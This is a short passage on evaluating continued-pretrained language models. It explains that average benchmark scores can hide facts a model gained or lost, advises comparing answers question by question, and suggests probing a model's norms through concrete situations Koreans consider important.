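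Average scores can hide which facts a model gained or lost in continued pretraining. If the score rises from 60 right answers out of 100 to 65, the derivative may have learned 5 facts, or learned 15 and lost 10. Developers should therefore compare the two models' answers question by question. For norms and values, Yao and colleagues' results suggest asking the model what it would do in concrete situations that Koreans themselves consider important, and which considerations it would put first.
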